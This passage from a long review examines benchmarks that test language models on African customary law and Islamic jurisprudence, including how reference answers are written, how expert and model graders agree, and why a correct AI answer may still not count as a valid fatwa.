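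The prompt encouraged that approach by telling the models, in English, that each scenario was Yoruba. AfriNORM therefore can't show which norms models apply when the prompt doesn't name a community. Wang and Suresh's chatbots applied American or Chinese rules when the question named no country, and models might likewise give generic advice to a Yoruba user who didn't mention being Yoruba. AfriNORM provides evidence of a different risk, that a model can present a made-up custom as real even when it has been told which culture the question concerns. An outsider would probably find that harder to spot than generic advice.

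The results for the stronger models are much less conclusive. GPT-5 scored 98.5 percent in English and 89.2 percent in Yoruba, a difference of six questions. If its results changed on only those six questions, chance would shift all six in the same direction about 3 percent of the time. If it also correctly answered in Yoruba the one question it missed in English, the figure would be about 7 percent. Gemini's drop of four questions could easily be due to chance. Both models scored 58 out of 65 in Yoruba, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79 to 95 percent.

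The order of the options may also have affected the scores. The researchers write that they placed the correct answer first, and the sample reply in their prompt is "A", so a model that copied the sample would have scored well if nobody shuffled the options. The order probably varied, since the local greeting appears to be option C in one published question, but the paper doesn't describe any shuffling.

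As with customary law, the reference answers are the hardest part to check. Local experts wrote them, but the paper doesn't report how many there were or how often they agreed. Each question has only one answer marked correct, though that answer has to hold for tens of millions of people from different towns and religions.

### Tests that come close

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no benchmark for customary law itself in Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya, South Africa or Indonesia (where it is called *adat*), or for the law of Māori or First Nations communities. It is less clear whether one exists for the Pacific islands.

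Some existing tests come from places with customary law but cover other material. *IndoCulture* (2024) tests models on regional customs in 11 Indonesian provinces, such as traditional dress in Aceh. A model can know these customs without knowing who inherits a family's rice field under customary law. *Can AI think like a lawyer?* (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three problems in South African private law. All three concerned rules derived from Roman law, such as an owner's liability for harm done by an animal, rather than customary law. MizanQA's Moroccan exam questions have no separate category for custom.

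Ubanyionwu's *The Paradigm Shift in the Handling of Customary Law Cases in Nigeria* discusses using AI to document and codify customary law. That could help courts that struggle to find the rules, but it could also repeat the problem in *Bhe*. If a model turned interviews into a code, it would create another official version of the law, which judges might keep applying after the community's practices had changed.

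### What a sound test would record

A test question about a first wife's consent to a second marriage, for example, should name a particular community, such as Tsonga families in one district, and give the date of the second marriage. It should also specify whether the answer is what people there expect or what a court would order.

Researchers would then put the same facts to perhaps a dozen people separately. Half should be women, and some should hold no traditional office, since chiefs and elders may have an interest in one version of the rule. The interviewer should also ask what happens to a husband who ignores the rule. If an informant says people would think him rude but still treat the second marriage as valid, the informant may be describing manners rather than law.

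The reference answer should include any disagreement among the people interviewed. Suppose seven of the 12 say that the husband must get his wife's consent and five say that he need only tell her. A model's answer would be right only if it reported both views. If the seven all came from one village and the five from another, the researchers should split the question in two, because they would have found two local rules. They would also need to repeat the interviews every few years and keep the old answers with their dates, because a question about a marriage in 2008 may still depend on the older rule.

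AfriNORM gives each wrong option a purpose, and that approach would work well here. One wrong option could be the rule in an old textbook, another the real rule of a neighbouring community, and a third an invented custom. A model that kept choosing the textbook rule would be out of date, while one that chose the neighbours' rule would be confusing one community with another. Asking each question with and without the community's name would test the fallback explanation directly.

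Even a very capable model may have had no chance to learn a rule that nobody has written down. A test should therefore give credit for answering "I don't know the current practice" and suggesting whom to ask. Researchers could also put the informants' statements in the prompt and check whether the answer reports their disagreement or reduces it to a single rule. The nine statements in the Tsonga case would be a good place to start.

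## How answers are graded and how far experts agree

A test on fiqh is easier to write than one on unwritten custom, because jurists have recorded their rulings in books. But grading an open answer still takes several steps. One person writes a reference answer from the book, another writes the marking rules (the rubric), and a person or a model judge compares the open answer with the reference. A mistake at any step can change the score, and nobody can tell from the score alone which step went wrong.

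### Who writes the reference answer

An associate professor of law wrote IslamicLegalBench's source questions and answers alone, then supervised their conversion into test questions. Elmahjub and colleagues say they didn't measure agreement between experts at this stage because the answers came directly from authoritative texts. They also say that experts validated the reference answers, but they don't describe how.

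Relying on one reader may be enough when the answer is the name of a book's author, but it is riskier when the reader has to decide which sentences state a condition and which only comment on it. The expert's list of al-Quduri's conditions for a salam (advance-payment) contract leaves out the place of delivery, so when Claude Sonnet 4.5 included it, the researchers treated it as invented. But islam.wiki, an unsigned online encyclopedia, lists an agreed place of delivery among al-Quduri's conditions.

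An unsigned web page is weak evidence, but if it is right, Claude was penalised for a true statement. The question that tests whether models object to a false claim of eight conditions would also have a wrong reference answer, since that answer gives the number as six. A second reader could have checked both against the book in a few minutes.

FiqhQA started from an encyclopedia that already sets out the four schools' positions, so Atif and colleagues had less to decide, though they still had to clarify some ambiguous entries. Native Arabic speakers reviewed the questions and answers that GPT-4o generated, which is a better check on the language than on the law. Because the researchers knew the Hanafi school best, they were probably more likely to miss a mistake in a Maliki entry. If, for example, 5 percent of the Maliki references and 1 percent of the Hanafi ones were wrong, a model that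 answered every question correctly would score 95 percent on Maliki law and 99 percent on Hanafi law. The researchers have published the data and invite specialists to send corrections.

Using a court's judgment as the reference avoids relying on one scholar's reading, but the court has information that the model lacks. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4's written assessments of 30 recent freedom-of-expression cases with those of the European Court of Human Rights. In one case, about printouts sent to a prisoner in Turkey, the court accepted that the authorities had a legal basis for interfering because neither side disputed it. GPT-5.4 wasn't given the parties' submissions, and a lawyer with the same papers couldn't have known that the point was undisputed. The model wrote that the facts "strongly" supported the opposite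 finding, and got a low mark, mainly for being vague.

### Agreement on Islamic law

To check the grading of IslamicLegalBench, two experts in Islamic law each marked 140 answers without seeing the other's marks or those of the model judge, OpenAI's o3. All three used the same marking manual to score each answer and record whether it contained a "hallucination", meaning invented content. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each pair of graders.

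| Graders | Score | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| o3 and expert 1 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| o3 and expert 2 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Average of o3's two kappas | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Elmahjub and colleagues report an overall agreement of 0.816, or 81.6 percent, between the experts and the judge. The figure is the average of o3's two kappas for hallucination, (0.767 + 0.865) / 2. A kappa is not a percentage of agreement, and the average is not an overall figure because it leaves out the agreement between the two experts, which was lower.

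Kappa counts only agreement beyond chance, so it also differs from the percentage of matching marks. Suppose o3 and an expert each found a hallucination in 40 percent of the answers. By chance, they would agree on 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 of them. A kappa of 0.816 would then mean that they agreed on 0.52 + 0.816 × 0.48 ≈ 0.91 of the answers, or about 128 of the 140. Writing kappa as a percentage therefore makes the graders look less consistent than they were.

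The European study shows how far apart the two measures can be. Three senior law students, supervised by a legal expert, recorded whether each of GPT-5.4's assessments contained the four steps that the court follows in these cases. Their marks matched 97 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.14. The published figures imply that only about 13 of the students' 720 marks were "absent". Graders who gave that few "absent" marks at random would still agree about 96.5 percent of the time, leaving almost no agreement beyond chance for kappa to measure. Researchers should publish both figures, since neither is enough alone.

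On IslamicLegalBench, o3 agreed with each expert more than the experts agreed with each other. This can happen if o3 usually matched one of them when they differed. The difference may also be due to chance, because with 140 answers each kappa could easily be off by about 0.1. The researchers chose o3 after comparing it with five other models on part of the benchmark. If any of the 140 answers came from that comparison, o3's agreement would be slightly inflated.

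Even so, this is good evidence that o3 applies the marking manual about as consistently as another expert would, much as *LEXam*'s combined judge did with Swiss law. All three graders marked against the same reference answers, so the result isn't evidence that those answers are right.

For FiqhQA, two people graded the answers to a tenth of the questions in each language. Atif and colleagues also tried two language models as judges. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

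| Graders | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o and the people | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku and the people | 0.73 | 0.46 |

By a common rule of thumb, an alpha of at least 0.8 is reliable, and one between 0.667 and 0.8 supports only tentative conclusions. In Arabic, agreement between the two human graders barely reached the lower threshold. GPT-4o agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other, so replacing it with a human grader might not have made the Arabic marks much more consistent. Claude 3.5 Haiku was clearly a poor judge of Arabic answers, and GPT-4o was the better choice. Because the graders agreed so loosely, differences of two or three points between models on the Arabic questions mean little.

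### Grading the reasoning itself

IslamicLegalBench does not grade a model's reasoning, because its references contain only final answers. Raina and colleagues tried to grade reasoning by having the law students rate, from 1 to 5, how fully GPT-5.4 carried out each step compared with the court. The students were not independent legal experts, and they found it hard to rate the steps consistently. Their ratings were within one point of each other 87 percent of the time, but alpha was only 0.09.

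Raina and colleagues attribute the low alpha to the marks being bunched at 4 and 5. That partly explains it, but the bunching also means graders will usually be within a point of each other whatever they think of the answer. An alpha of 0.09 means the students hardly agreed on which individual assessments were better, though they did agree on the ranking of the three prompts. Instructions written by a legal expert produced the fullest reasoning, followed by the court's official guide and then a prompt with no guidance on method.

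The researchers also used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as judges. The models agreed with each other much more than the students did (an alpha of 0.41), but their marks correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that model judges are consistent but can't replace human graders.

The conclusion may be right, but this is weak evidence for it, because the students' average is such a noisy standard. A textbook formula estimates how reliable the average of three graders is from their agreement with each other:

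reliability of the average = 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

Even a perfect judge of legal reasoning could expect a correlation of only about √0.23 = 0.48 with such an average, so GPT-5.5's 0.33 is respectable by comparison. The three judges may share a bias, as the researchers suspect, or their scores may reflect real differences that the students marked inconsistently. Using more graders, with more experience, would help show which explanation is right.

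The same noise weakens another finding, that the quality of GPT-5.4's reasoning had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether it correctly predicted the court's decision. Marks this inconsistent could hide a modest correlation. The study has better evidence for its warning against using predictions to measure reasoning. The human grading covered 22 cases, and the court found a violation in about 17 of them, so a program that always answered "violation" would have been as accurate as GPT-5.4 was with two of the three prompts.

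### One answer under two rubrics

Suppose a model has to give the Maliki position on FiqhQA's question about the absent funeral prayer. It gives the right ruling (not prescribed) and the right reason (a privilege of the Prophet), and adds that the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools do prescribe the prayer. The ruling and the reason match FiqhQA's reference answer. The statement about the other schools is also true, but it isn't in the reference.

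Under IslamicLegalBench's rubric, the grader lists the essential elements of the reference answer, here the ruling and the reason. The answer contains both, and the extra sentence doesn't lower the score, so it gets 2 out of 2. FiqhQA's rubric requires identical meaning for 3 points, so the extra sentence may reduce the mark to 2, although Atif and colleagues note that scholars often add such information when they answer people's questions. If a fifth of a model's answers were right but included a sentence like this, its share of fully correct answers could differ by 20 percentage points between the two rubrics.

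The next table shows the likely marks for this answer and four others to the same question.

| Answer | FiqhQA (1 to 3) | IslamicLegalBench (0 to 2) | Counted as a hallucination by IslamicLegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ruling and reason, true extra sentence | 2 | 2 | No |
| Right ruling, no reason | 2 | 1 | No |
| Right ruling, invented reason | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Opposite ruling | 1 | 0 | Yes |
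| "I don't know" | Recorded separately | Recorded as a refusal | No |

FiqhQA's rubric would probably give the first three answers the same mark, although the first is the most helpful to a user and the third contains a falsehood. IslamicLegalBench's rubric separates them, but it counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, even when the model made nothing up. For example, a model that gives the Shafi'i ruling when asked for the Maliki one has confused two schools but hasn't invented a ruling.

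Every wrong answer automatically counts as a hallucination, so the published hallucination rates partly repeat the error rates. With worked examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 19 percent, and 12 of those 19 points came from wrong answers. For GPT-5, wrong answers accounted for 14 of 21 points.

The published figures don't always follow the rule, either. On the 17 questions that connect a case to a legal maxim, Grok-4 gave three wrong answers but had a reported hallucination rate of zero. GPT-5 gave four wrong answers, of which only one counted as a hallucination. Perhaps o3 applied the rule inconsistently, or the two sets of figures came from different rounds of grading. Either way, small differences between models' hallucination rates are unreliable.

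The definitions of the scores also overlap. An answer is "incorrect" if it contains any inaccurate information compared with the reference, but a "partially correct" answer may include invented details. Claude's list of salam conditions fits both definitions, because some of the conditions were right and two were supposedly invented. It got 1 out of 2, but a stricter grader could have given it 0 under the same manual.

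Legal terms such as *wajib* and *fard* would be a problem even with a better scale, because Hanafi jurists distinguish them and most others don't. Suppose the reference answer is *wajib* and the model's answer is *fard*. The model is wrong if the question is about the Hanafi position on the late-night *witr* prayer, but right if it is about the Shafi'i position on the five daily prayers. FiqhQA's grading prompt gives the judge only the two answers, so the judge can't distinguish these cases unless one of the answers names the school. Adding the school and a short list of its terms to the prompt would be an easy improvement.

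### Judges from the same company as a tested model

OpenAI's o3 graded nine models for IslamicLegalBench, two of which, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, also come from OpenAI. GPT-4o graded its own answers on FiqhQA. A model judge might favour answers that resemble its own in style or share its mistakes, and hiding the models' names wouldn't prevent this.

There is little sign that favouritism decided the ranking on IslamicLegalBench. GPT-OSS-120B did badly, and much of GPT-5's lead over Claude can be explained by Claude declining to answer more often. On the 305 questions mainly about law, GPT-5 got 18 more right than Claude. Ten of those were questions about which jurists a book cites, a group of 83 in which Claude declined to answer 22 and GPT-5 declined one. Favouritism could still have had a small effect on the other eight.

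In *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025) used o3 to grade longer religious writing. The team, which included several of the researchers behind IslamicLegalBench, asked GPT-4o, Ansari and Fanar for essays on 50 titles taken from Islamic blogs. The judge, an agent with access to tools, looked up Qur'anic verses and searched the web to check citations, then scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six criteria. A second agent compared the three essays on each title and chose the best on each of several criteria.

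The two methods ranked different models first for accuracy on Islam. GPT-4o had the highest average score when the first agent graded essays separately (3.93, against 3.68 for Ansari and 2.76 for Fanar). In the side-by-side comparisons, Ansari's essay was rated most accurate on 42 of the 50 topics and GPT-4o's on the other eight. One person reviewed the agents' output and saw no need for changes, but that doesn't show which ranking is right. Both methods put Fanar last. A bias towards OpenAI's style in the judging could have helped both of the other models, since GPT-4o and o3 are OpenAI models and Ansari was built partly on GPT-4o.

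Researchers can measure favouritism if experts have graded some of the same answers:

favouritism = (judge's average mark − experts' average mark, for models from the judge's company) − (the same difference for all other models)

Suppose the judge and the experts score answers from 0 to 2. For models from the judge's own company, the judge's average is 1.50 and the experts' is 1.40, a gap of 0.10. For other models, the judge's average is 1.25 and the experts' is 1.20, a gap of 0.05. Favouritism is the difference between the two gaps, 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. If the judge scores all models too high by the same amount, its favouritism is zero, which is right because the ranking doesn't change.

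Elmahjub and colleagues could calculate this from their 140 answers. If the answers are spread evenly over the nine models, only about 31 come from OpenAI models, so the calculation would detect a bias only if it were large.

In the European study, GPT-5.5 marked the work of its predecessor, GPT-5.4, and its average marks were within 0.01 of the students' for both completeness and conciseness. On conciseness, Claude Opus 4.7 was about half a point stricter than the students, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was 0.44 points more generous. So GPT-5.5 showed no sign of inflating its predecessor's marks, although the choice of judge could change the conciseness mark by almost a point. Raina and colleagues tested only one model, so they can't show whether GPT-5.5 would have marked a competitor more harshly.

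A simpler check is to regrade the answers with a judge from a company that has no model in the test. For FiqhQA, Claude 3.5 Haiku could be that judge, at least in English, where its grades matched the human graders' almost as well as GPT-4o's did. If GPT-4o still ranked first, there would be much less reason to suspect that grading its own answers had raised its score.

### Why a correct answer may not be a fatwa

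Several Islamic authorities object to AI-issued fatwas for a reason that better grading wouldn't address. In their view, even if a model gave the right ruling with the right reason and source, its answer wouldn't be a valid fatwa, because a fatwa must come from a mufti, a qualified scholar who judges the questioner's situation and takes responsibility for the answer. Elmahjub and colleagues report that the Indonesian organisation Nahdlatul Ulama prohibits chatbots from issuing fatwas because they lack a mufti's wisdom and intuition. Clerical leaders in Iran have said that robots can't replace senior clerics. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy wants qualified scholars to check anything that AI produces on religious matters.

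This view has classical roots. Ibn Qayyim al-Jawziyya argued that one legal principle can lead to different outcomes in different circumstances, and Ibn Abd al-Barr held that a mufti must have moral integrity. If two men each write that they told their wives "you are divorced" while angry, a mufti might ask each of them how angry he was, what he meant and whether he had divorced her before, and then give them different answers. Omran and colleagues argue that models can't reliably judge a person's intention, local custom, social conditions or the consequences of a ruling. They see models as useful for juristic research but unable to take on a jurist's responsibility.

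Atif and colleagues discuss another religious argument, based on the Sunni tradition that a jurist who makes a sincere effort earns a reward even if the answer is wrong. An AI system can imitate a jurist's answer but may not be capable of the intention or the effort.

Benchmarks can be defended as tests of knowledge rather than authority. FiqhQA, for example, covers only the schools' established rulings and leaves out fatwas, which depend more on the individual case. A law exam is likewise a fair test of what students know, even though full marks give them no right to decide cases. This is a good defence of the benchmarks, but it doesn't justify a company using a high score to suggest that people can act on its chatbot's religious advice without consulting a scholar.

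Some of the authorities' concerns can be tested. Dar al-Ifta, Egypt's official fatwa body, makes a claim about accuracy when it warns that AI applications can't tell true content from false. Atif and colleagues argue that a competent system should notice when a question lacks an important fact and ask for it. A benchmark could leave out such a fact and give the mark only to models that ask. Malaysian scholars recommend that AI systems name the school they follow or present answers from several sources, and a rubric could easily reward that too.

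Saudi Arabia's Fatwa Robot avoids much of the problem by using only fatwas that scholars have approved and connecting the user to a scholar when none applies. Graders would then need to check whether it chose a fatwa that fits the user's situation. No benchmark can test whether an answer was sincere or determine who is responsible for harm caused by a wrong answer.

### A better grading procedure

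Mushtaq and colleagues propose that three to five scholars from different schools, regions and specialties evaluate the answers to each prompt, with a process for resolving disagreements. For questions about a particular school, it would be better to have several experts from that school. If a panel has one Hanafi, one Maliki and one Shafi'i scholar, the other two are not well placed to notice when the Maliki scholar misstates Maliki law.

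The work could go as follows:

1. Three specialists in a school answer each question separately, with the books open, and note the passage they relied on. They then compare answers and correct any slips.
2. If they still disagree, the benchmark keeps each answer and records how many of them support it.
3. The specialists divide each reference answer into the ruling, any conditions and the reason, so that each can have its own mark. They also list equivalent terms and true additions that shouldn't lose marks.
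4. Two other specialists in the school grade a sample of the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers publish the percentage of matching marks and an agreement coefficient for each school and language.
5. Model judges from at least two companies grade the remaining answers, and a specialist decides whenever the judges disagree.

The third step is likely to help model judges as well as people. Raina and colleagues cite a benchmark based on the Greek bar exam, in which model judges matched the experts only when the rubric was tied to passages that experts had marked in the reference answer.

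Suppose, for example, that two of the three Hanafi specialists conclude that al-Quduri requires the parties to a salam contract to name the place of delivery, and the third counts only the other six conditions. The benchmark would accept both lists, so a model wouldn't lose marks for including the place or for leaving it out. The Shafi'i version would need a different reference answer, because SeekersGuidance's *What Are the Conditions and Contemporary Applications of a “Salam” Sale?* lists the place of delivery among that school's seven conditions. A model that omitted it there would lose a mark.

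The workload is manageable for a benchmark of FiqhQA's size. With 120 questions, four schools and three specialists per school, the first step requires 1,440 answers. At ten minutes each, that is 240 hours, or 20 hours for each of the 12 specialists.
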